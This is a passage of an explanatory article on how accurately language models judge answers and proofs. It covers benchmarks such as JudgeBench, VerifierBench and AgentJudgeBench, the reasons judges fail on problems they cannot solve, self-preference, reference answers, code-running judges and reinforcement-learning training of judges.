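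A typical missed error is a claim that the solution never fully proves. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted that two polynomials were equal everywhere after showing only that they were equal at a single point, which doesn't show that their coefficients match. The human expert caught the gap, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning it.

Random guessing on the first-error task would score far below the 50 that Pandit and colleagues give, because a judge must name the right step and the solutions have about nine steps each. A judge that reports no error half the time and otherwise picks a step at random would score about 10. The figure of 50 makes many judges look worse than chance, but the median score of 37.3, though poor, is well above it.

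Repeated attempts were effective on UOJ but did little here. Taking the majority verdict from up to 16 quick runs of GPT-oss 20B barely changed its score. On UOJ, one success among many failures is enough because the website detects it. A majority vote has no such check, so if the judge makes the same mistake in most runs, the final verdict is also wrong. Longer reasoning helped more, raising GPT-oss 120B from 61.5 to 74.6 on the step task.

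### University-level proofs

VerifierBench covers undergraduate and doctoral mathematics rather than olympiad problems. It contains 888 proofs written by language models and is half of a benchmark that Kong, Wu and colleagues built from exams, textbooks and a student contest (*AdvancedMathBench*, 2026). Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated checks, so the set is harder to judge than an ordinary sample.

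Experts with doctoral-level training labelled the proofs. They separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction can fix. This standard is more lenient than the one in Hard2Verify, where any flawed step makes the whole solution count as wrong.

The best score that Kong and colleagues highlight, 65.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, covers the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. They used GPT-oss 120B to compare each judge's reasons and the errors it located with the experts' notes, and a judge could lose credit for a correct verdict reached for bad reasons. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the verdict alone, at 76.0. Random guessing would score 50 on the verdict alone and less when reasons count.

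| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

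Qwen3.5-397B is the median of the 11 judges on both measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest accuracy on JudgeBench in spring 2026, accepted half of the invalid proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%.

GPT-5.5 mostly makes different errors. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness about things like conventional omissions and harmless notation. Some of these rejections might have counted as correct under Hard2Verify's stricter standard. GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs, mostly because of faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument.

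These judges may differ less in skill than in balanced F1. In the model of impressions and cutoffs, their acceptance and rejection rates imply a d of about 1.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. Each would then pick the valid proof in about 85% of random pairs of one valid and one invalid proof. Most of the difference in balanced F1 would come from their different cutoffs for accepting a proof. These estimates are rough because they assume that impressions vary equally for valid and invalid proofs.

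Kong and colleagues trained their own judge on the experts' annotations and had it accept a proof only when all eight separate checks did. On 94 proofs held back from training, it scored 82.1 on the verdict, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

When few proofs are valid, most of the proofs a lenient judge accepts can be invalid. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 100 times and 10 of its proofs are valid. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.8 would accept about 10 valid proofs and 56 invalid ones, so 15% of the proofs it accepted would be valid. For GPT-5.5, the figure would be 25%.

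## Why a judge fails on problems it cannot solve

A judge without a reference answer has to work out for itself which of two answers is right. The main explanation for its failures is that a model often can't pick the right answer to a problem it can't solve, so it goes by how the answers look. JudgeBench is based on this idea, and Tan and colleagues tested it by having four models both answer the benchmark's questions and judge the pairs of answers.

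### Solving and judging the same questions

Each cell below gives the percentage of questions the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly under the swap rule.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.57 / 56.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.57 / 64.29 |
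| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.71 / 56.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.29 / 47.14 |

(Tan and colleagues print Llama's solver figures for reasoning and maths the other way round. But 67.86% fits 38 of the 56 maths questions and 63.27% fits 62 of the 98 reasoning questions, so the two seem to have changed places.)

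The four models rank in the same order at solving problems as at judging answers. Each model's overall scores on the two tasks differ by at most two points, except Gemini 1.5 Pro's, which differ by seven.

The judge and solver scores are close partly because of the test itself. The swap rule penalises a judge for contradicting itself, while a solver answers only once. When Norman and colleagues counted single verdicts, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 12 points above its solver accuracy here. The Arena-Hard prompt also ties the judge's verdict to its own solution by requiring it to write an answer first. The shared ranking is therefore better evidence for the explanation than the closeness of the scores, though it covers only four models.

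Maths and coding don't fit the pattern. All four models judged better than they solved in maths, but worse in coding. Llama's advantage at judging maths was only one pair. In coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37 of the 42 problems but picked the correct program in only 27 pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 27 problems but judged 11 pairs correctly.

Tan and colleagues conclude that logical errors in maths are easier to identify and that programs are harder to evaluate. Another likely reason for the difference is that a maths solution ends in a value, which the judge can compare with its own result. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a judge that has written a correct program of its own still has to trace what each program in the pair does.

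### Do judges fail on the same questions they can't solve?

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) checks whether judges fail on the particular questions they can't solve, which matching averages don't prove. It splits the questions into those the judge had answered correctly and those it hadn't, and judges did significantly better on the first group. But a question that a model gets wrong is probably hard for other reasons too, so the split can't show that the judge's own failure to solve it caused the bad verdict.

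In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had each of 11 judges compare its own answers with another model's on questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. Across judges, the correlation between accuracy at solving problems and accuracy at judging answers was 0.795 on competition maths, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on programming.

This design inflates the correlation between solving and judging scores. A judge that always picked its own answer, without considering the other, would be right whenever it had solved the problem, so its judging score would rise with its solving score.

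*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem. Each of its 15 judges assessed answers by all 15 models, so only a small share were the judge's own. The judges accepted or rejected one answer at a time, on 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and 901 problems that require reasoning about a text. The models that were better at solving the problems were again better judges.

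The relation between solving and judging depended on difficulty. On problems the models solved a little under half the time, the two rose together almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. On problems they solved only 10% to 30% of the time, being a better solver helped much less. Judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% in maths and barely rose in the other two subjects. JudgeBench's filter probably puts many of its questions in the middle range of difficulty, where solving ability matters most.

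Zhou and colleagues also found that judges tended to write their own solution and compare the answer with it. When judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, their own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. In those cases, the judge marked down a correct answer for disagreeing with its flawed solution. The percentage is approximate because a language model did the counting.

### A simple calculation

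A small illustrative calculation, not taken from any of the studies, shows how much failing to solve a problem should lower a judge's score.

Suppose a judge solves a share s of the problems, and whenever it does, it picks the correct answer. When it fails, its own wrong answer matches the wrong answer in the pair with probability m, and the judge then picks that one. If its wrong answer matches neither, it guesses and is right half the time. This gives

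single-order accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/2

GPT-4o's solver accuracy is roughly 55% (s = 0.55). At that level, if the judge's mistakes never match the wrong answer it is shown (m = 0), it is right on the 55% of problems it solves and on half of the remaining 45%, so its accuracy is 77.5%. If its mistakes always match (m = 1), it is wrong on every problem it fails to solve, and its accuracy is 55%. Judging is then no easier than solving, even though the judge has only two answers to choose from.

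If a model's wrong answers to a ten-option question were random, they would match the wrong answer in the pair one time in nine, and the judge's accuracy would be 75%. But models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for instance, three model judges repeated another judge's wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

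The swap rule brings judging even closer to solving, because coin flips then succeed on only a quarter of the pairs and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. With s at 0.55, possible scores run from 55% to 66%. GPT-4o's 56.57% is near the bottom of that range.

The formula also implies that, even with m = 0, single-order accuracy can't exceed (1 + s)/2 unless the judge can check some answers that it couldn't have produced. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% on JudgeBench in the test by Norman and colleagues, so either it can solve at least 91% of the questions or it can check answers to some that it can't solve.

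### Judging pairs it wrote itself

By this reasoning, a judge should do especially badly on pairs built from its own answers. The filter selects questions that the judge solves only some of the time, which lowers s. The judge has also produced the wrong answer itself, which raises m.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the answer pairs written by GPT-4o correctly, but only 44.8% of the pairs it had written itself, which is consistent with a judge failing on problems it cannot solve. A preference for its own writing can't explain the drop, because Claude wrote both answers in each of the latter pairs.

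Claude's pairs are also harder for other judges. GPT-4o's smaller fall on them, from 56.6% to 53.9%, allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose that Claude's pairs cost any judge h points, and that judging its own pairs costs either model a further o points. Then

h + o = 64.3 − 44.8 = 19.5

h − o = 56.6 − 53.9 = 2.7

The solution is h = 11.1 and o = 8.4, so an estimated 11 points of Claude's fall come from the harder pairs and 8 from judging its own answers. The second figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. The calculation also assumes that both models lose the same number of points from judging their own answers, which may not be true.

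A score near chance is therefore a fact about a judge and a set of pairs together.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a related test with newer models. A model improved answers with and without feedback from a user, and judges chose between the two versions in cases where the one made with feedback should win. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 67.6% of the time when judging its own versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 80.8% of the time on the same versions. When the versions came from a larger model, that model chose correctly 54.4% of the time and Gemini 54.6%.

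An outside judge helped only when it was much more capable than the writer. This test only partly replicates the one on JudgeBench, because it used synthetic data and a different kind of pair.

The ability of the model that wrote the answer also matters when a different model judges it, as CodeJudgeBench showed for programs. On Zhou and colleagues' maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. They included only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't just because strong models fail on harder questions. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, whereas strong models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, which left fewer signs of error.

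### What decides the verdict instead

A judge that can't tell which answer is correct usually still has to pick one. Its choice then depends sometimes on position bias and sometimes on features of the answers themselves.

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges pairs of maths solutions, mostly by two different models. When only one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the correct solution came from a model that was much better at maths than the other, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker model. Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models present their solutions more convincingly, and so mislead the judges when those solutions are wrong.

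Another possible explanation is that the judge reached the same wrong answer as the strong model. A problem that a weak model solves and a strong one gets wrong probably has a tempting wrong answer. Answer pairs for such problems have a high m in the formula, so accuracy could fall below 20% even if style had no effect.

Stephan and colleagues could also predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of style, such as sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. A judge that checked every step would also be fairly predictable from style, because style helps to identify which model wrote an answer and the better model is usually right. The result is therefore too weak to support their suggestion that the judges largely ignored the reasoning.

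*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) provides clearer evidence, because it compares verdicts on answers shown with and without their reasoning. Seeing the reasoning misled judges about whether the answer was correct. The pattern was similar when a model judged an answer it had just written, so the reasoning itself seems to cause the effect, regardless of which model wrote it.

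Length can also mislead a judge, but a preference for longer answers isn't always a bias, since the longer answer is sometimes better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, therefore measures how much more often a judge prefers the longer answer than people do on the same comparisons. Cao and colleagues found that wordier answers tended to win in one dataset, Nectar, but to lose in another, PPE Best-of-K, where the labels reflect correctness. A judge that has learned to favour length from data like Nectar would be worse at picking correct answers in PPE Best-of-K.

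### Do judges disagree about correctness or about its importance?

A judge can pick the wrong answer because it misjudges which answer is correct, or because it gives more weight to something else. Cao and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They asked 21 judges to choose the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs and, in separate prompts, to say which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or correctness.

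When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed about the attributes in 85.9% of comparisons on average. They agreed far less often about correctness:

| Attribute | Agreement when the judges chose different winners |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% |

Chance would produce about 50% agreement. The comparisons include only judgments that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed, so position bias doesn't explain the disagreement. The low agreement on correctness fits the main explanation, because judges that can't tell which answer is right will often disagree about it.

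The contrast is probably exaggerated, though. If correctness strongly influences a judge's overall choice, then selecting pairs where two judges chose different winners also selects pairs where they disagreed about correctness. In addition, most of the pairs come from preference data and aren't hard problems with one right answer and one wrong one.

To see how much each attribute counted, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to every judge's choices:

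P(A wins) ≈ σ(b + w · d)

Here d lists the judge's findings on the attributes, w holds the weight of each attribute, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The weights differed between judges. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions.

Some wrong verdicts may therefore come from a judge that recognises the correct answer but prefers the other one. When two judges had both judged the same 20 or more attributes consistently and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. The attribute weights summarise a pattern in a judge's choices, but don't show how the model arrived at them. Gemma 4 31B beat Gemma 3 27B by 21 points on JudgeBench, which could be because it is better at solving the problems, weights attributes differently, or both.

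### Favouring answers like its own

A judge can also choose an answer because it resembles what the judge would have written. Early work attributed this to judges recognising their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that a judge's preference for its own text rises in proportion to its ability to recognise it.

A judge can strongly prefer its own answer even when that answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues looked at questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model correctly. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of these cases in competition maths and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer.

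These percentages don't show that the judge favours itself. A model that got a question wrong might well pick the same wrong answer if another model had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by keeping the question and the correct answer and replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. They measure self-preference as

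Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19.3 points depend on who wrote the answer. In competition maths, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a slightly lower probability than other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported went beyond the baseline set by other models' wrong answers. Most of that apparent self-preference came from judges assessing questions they couldn't answer.

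The remaining preference could still be due to shared mistakes, since another model's wrong answer may differ from the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, so the judge probably has a small preference for its own wording.

Most of the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and results for newer ones conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *K-Bench* (2026) used three judges to score models on scientific tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three but markedly less strict with its own work, while Grok 4.5 barely favoured its own.

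Both studies use the other judges as the baseline, which controls for the quality of the answers. But a judge that approves an answer because it would make the same mistake still appears to favour itself. Distinguishing shared mistakes from self-preference requires a control like the one by Roytburg and colleagues.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found that judging their own model's answers had no effect on how well judges detected planted mistakes. Three models wrote answers based on supplied documents, researchers introduced errors into the answers, and all three models then looked for those errors. Judges detected errors in their own model's answers about as often as the other two judges did, with a difference of 0.5 points and an interval from 2.7 points worse to 1.7 points better. A judge isn't especially likely to share a planted mistake, and these judges could check the answers against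 the documents.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 12 models and found that a judge also accepted more of another model's wrong answers the more that model's solutions resembled its own. They measured resemblance by comparing numerical representations of the solution texts.

### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, which seems to contradict the idea that a judge must be able to solve the problem. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a solver has to search through a vast number of possible answers and a checker doesn't. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between what a model can produce and what it can check.

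A model can learn to recognise correct solutions to a problem without learning to produce them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles but not to find them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start.

On JudgeBench, judges did little better than solvers outside maths, even though choosing between two answers is easier than checking a single answer, which is itself easier than solving the problem.

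Part of the reason is that checking some answers requires a search of its own. A proposed route through a network contains everything needed to check it, but a program is correct only if it works on every valid input, so a judge that can't run it has to look for an input on which it fails. A long proof can contain an error at any step. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that solving can even be easier than checking when a problem has many correct answers, because the solver needs to find only one, whereas the checker has to classify whichever answer it receives. Programming problems have many correct answers, which may be another reason all four models were worse at judging code than at writing it.

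Lu and colleagues compared subjects directly, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measure the benefit of checking as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver accuracy

For example, suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are correct, which is 22 points higher than the solver's accuracy without the judge.

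Gains were highest for Sudoku, 3SAT (a type of logic puzzle) and two sets of school maths problems. They were lower for questions about science, social science and common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The judge also had no shortcut for checking matrix multiplication.

Judges gained least from checking their own answers. For the newer models, this may be partly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

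JudgeBench's maths and knowledge results agree with this division. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved only 33% of the knowledge questions but judged 49% of the pairs correctly, which it could have done without any skill at checking. Under the formula for the swap rule, a judge that solves 33% and guesses at random on the rest would score 50% if its own wrong answers never matched the one shown. In maths, the same calculation gives Gemini at most 53%, but it scored 64%. Gemini probably did some real checking there, but the evidence isn't firm, because there were only 56 pairs and Gemini may have guessed the same answer in both orders.

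JudgeBench's reasoning pairs fit less well, because logic puzzles should also be easy to check, yet the models gained little or nothing on them. How easily a judge can check an answer may depend on what the answer contains. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid line by line, but if an answer names only the person in the third house, the judge has to work through most of the puzzle to check it.

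Researchers disagree about whether models can recognise correct facts better than they can recall them. Earlier work with the model Qwen-2 found no such gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that the gap does exist and that the earlier work found none because the facts it tested were widely covered. If a model can already recall a fact, recognising it adds nothing. A gap could appear for facts that a model has only partly learned. For example, it might recognise the right muscle when an answer names it but be unable to name the muscle unprompted.

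## Making a judge more accurate

A judge does much better on a problem it can't solve when it is given the correct answer. If nobody has that answer, developers can change the prompt, let the judge reason for longer, give it tools, train it or combine it with other judges, but the gains are smaller and less predictable.

### Reference answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, seeing each pair in both orders. If a judge's two verdicts on a pair contradicted each other, the researchers counted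 the result as a tie.

The judges evaluated answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The judges also answered the questions themselves, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows agreement between the judge and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
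|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A human reference helped by far the most on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. With one, Llama 3.3 70B judged those questions almost as well as the ones it had answered correctly. The reference can also matter more than the size of the judge, since Qwen 2.5 7B with human references sometimes did better than GPT-4o without any.

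Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped on questions it had solved. On questions it had got wrong, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because it was comparing both answers with its own wrong answer. Prompts that make a judge write its own solution first, such as the Arena-Hard prompt, may carry the same risk.

Writing, cleaning and checking each question and its reference took about an hour. That time can be worth spending on a fixed test set, because the same reference can be used to judge every model's answer. Writing references is impractical for a live product, where users keep asking new questions.

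A cheaper method is to have a model write the reference and a person check it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's checked answers and 0.46 when given no reference. The margins of error on the first two figures overlap, so whether the reference is correct seems to matter more than who wrote it.

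Checking the references is essential. When Krumdick and colleagues edited the references to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, far below the score with no reference. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not cause this drop (kappa was 0.50). Some judges detected the error in a wrong reference and did not follow it, but most of the time they marked correct answers down. Errors in references are common in practice. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that the researchers reviewed had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

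### When a correct reference lowers the score

Giving a judge a correct reference answer doesn't always make it more accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans in which a model chooses which software tools to call, fills in their inputs and puts the calls in order. Each of the benchmark's 3,808 tasks has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions word the user's request more vaguely, but the correct sequence of calls stays the same.

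A fixed program marks each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how much of the request they cover. The judge marks the same four qualities with 0, 0.5 or 1, and its score is the average of

1 − |program's mark − judge's mark|

The figures below are averages over plans by four open-weight models, calculated from the detailed results and expressed as percentages.

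| Judge | Easy, with reference | Easy, without | Hard, with reference | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 94.0 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 93.1 | 91.6 | 83.3 | 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 92.0 | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 87.4 | 90.6 | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 92.1 | 78.1 | 78.8 |

From the easy to the hard versions, the judges' scores fell by about 13 points on average without a reference and 9 with one. But over all three levels, the reference lowered GPT-5.4's score by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Nearly all of that loss came from the easy and medium versions. On the hard ones, the reference raised GPT-5.4's score by about a point and lowered Gemini's by less than one.

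Verma and colleagues think these two judges followed the reference too closely and marked down workable plans that used a different order. The program also takes marks off for this, so the judges must have been even stricter.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave Gemini references from unrelated tasks. On the medium and hard versions, it scored exactly the same as with the correct references. They take this as proof that it was following whatever reference it saw. But a judge that followed an unrelated reference should have marked nearly every plan as wrong, which would have changed its score. Some of this test's figures for correct references also differ from those in the main results. The reason for the loss is still unclear.

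The prompts also differed in that the one without a reference made full marks the default. A judge that gave every plan full marks would score the average mark that the program gave those plans, regardless of how well it could judge. This may partly explain why all six judges scored within about two points of one another on the hard versions. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, scores on the hard versions rose by a point or less for plans by the three strongest models, but by 4 to 6 points for plans by the two weakest.

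### Prompts and reasoning effort

Changing the prompt is easy, but its effect is hard to predict. Verma and colleagues compared a structured prompt, which has the judge mark each quality separately, with a prompt for a free-form assessment. With a reference available, the structured prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged plans by a weaker model, the structured prompt raised its score by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Krumdick and colleagues reworded their grading prompt and saw no meaningful change.

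Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, mattered even less. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 never changed the scores in AgentJudgeBench by more than 0.6 points.

Longer reasoning has a much larger effect on JudgeBench scores. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Under the swap rule, it judged 247 of 350 pairs correctly (70.57%) at low effort, 268 (76.57%) at medium and 283 (80.86%) at high.

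The overall gain is too large to be luck. o3-mini failed on 103 pairs at low effort and 67 at high effort, so it got at most 170 pairs right at only one setting. With 170 such pairs, chance would usually produce a difference of no more than about 26, and the actual difference was 36. The two smaller steps that make up this gain, of 21 and 15 pairs, are less certain.

In AgentJudgeBench, however, reasoning made almost no difference. Verma and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with reasoning on and off in 24 comparisons, covering four plan-writing models, three levels of difficulty and both reference conditions. Turning reasoning on or off never changed the score by more than 0.3 points.

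Differences between the tasks probably explain the contrast. On JudgeBench, the judge has to work out which answer is right, and more reasoning gives it a better chance of doing so. In AgentJudgeBench, a judge given a reference mostly compares two lists of calls. Without a reference, the instruction to start from full marks may have left little for reasoning to change. The AgentJudgeBench result also comes from a single judge, so it is weak evidence against using more reasoning on hard problems.

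Longer reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge, and it makes every verdict slower and more expensive. Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles the cost.

### Letting the judge run code

A judge that writes out its reasoning can still miscount or make a mistake in a calculation. Running code avoids this. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge called TIR-Judge that can write Python programs and read their output before it decides. They describe each step as

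(r_k, c_k) ~ J(x ⊕ s_{k−1}),  o_k = I(c_k)

Here x is the question with its candidate answers, and s_{k−1} is everything the judge has written and read so far. The judge J uses these to write reasoning r_k and code c_k. The interpreter I runs the code and returns the output o_k. All three are added to the record, and the judge either writes more code or gives its verdict. During training, Xu and colleagues rewarded the judge for using no more than three code runs.

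In one example, a user asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away. The letter must be entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted the Os in both responses and checked for lowercase text. The program found 58 Os in response A and 60 in response B, but B also contained some lowercase letters, so the judge picked A.

Qwen3-8B, the base model for this version of TIR-Judge, tried to count the Os without running code. It got 23 for A and 20 for B, judged that both letters failed, and then chose B on the grounds that it had more Os, even though its own count for B was lower.

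Giving a judge access to code rarely helps on its own, though. The table compares judges without code, the same models with code but no extra training, and the trained versions. PPE Correctness is a set of answers with checkable labels. In each row, the judge compared two answers at a time.

| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.9 | 60.4 | 34.5 |
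| Qwen3-4B with code | 63.0 | 60.8 | 29.2 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | 73.7 | 76.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 65.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with code | 65.9 | 65.7 | 54.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 72.0 | 75.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 74.8 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with code | 74.6 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| RM-R1 32B, text only | 78.4 | 75.6 | 65.8 |

Without extra training, all three models scored lower on JudgeBench when they used code. Across Xu and colleagues' six benchmarks, code lowered the score in 14 of 18 comparisons. The untrained Qwen model made syntax errors in about 5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for TIR-Judge-Zero.

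The trained judges did much better. To measure how much of the gain came from the code, Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data with code switched off. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and following precise instructions, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

Results by subject also suggest that both the code and the training matter. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 22 points higher than Qwen3-8B on following checkable instructions and 14 points higher on maths, but only 3 points higher on MMLU-Pro questions, where code is less often useful. The 4-billion-parameter version still gained 11 points on MMLU-Pro.

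Running code helps a judge only with questions that code can settle. A program can count letters or redo a sum, but it can't work out which muscle moves the jaw to the right. The judge also has to choose useful tests. If it tests two programs only on inputs that both handle correctly, the results won't show which one is wrong. A bigger judge without tools can also be the better choice. RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters beat both versions of TIR-Judge on JudgeBench, although it did worse on programming.

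Xu and colleagues found that their judge, which runs code, was faster than the text-based judges they compared it with, though a developer needs a secure environment for running the code. They had built its training data from short solutions with few runs of code.

### Training on pairs with known winners

TIR-Judge learned through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. For each training pair, the judge writes several verdicts with their reasoning, and a program compares each verdict with the known winner. In a common version of the method, the size of the adjustment depends on

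A_i = (R_i − mean of all R) / standard deviation of all R

R_i is the reward for attempt i. Suppose the judge makes four attempts and picks the right answer in three of them, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an A of about +0.6, and the wrong one gets about −1.7. Training then makes the judge more likely to produce the text of the correct attempts and less likely to produce that of the wrong one.

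If all four attempts earn the same reward, every A is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair. Xu and colleagues left out such pairs. The useful training pairs are therefore those the judge gets right only some of the time, much like the questions JudgeBench keeps. When the judge chooses between two answers, a guess earns the reward half the time, so training will also reinforce some faulty reasoning.

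TIR-Judge's reward also depends on its code and the format of its reply:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1[code and format are acceptable])

R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict with faulty code scores only 0.1, and a wrong verdict scores 0 however good the code is.

The training data contained about 26,000 preference examples. Some came from human ratings. For others, open models answered questions with known solutions, and a program separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones. This second method needs no human raters, but it works only for questions with an answer key or a test. The researchers removed any training question that shared eight consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark.

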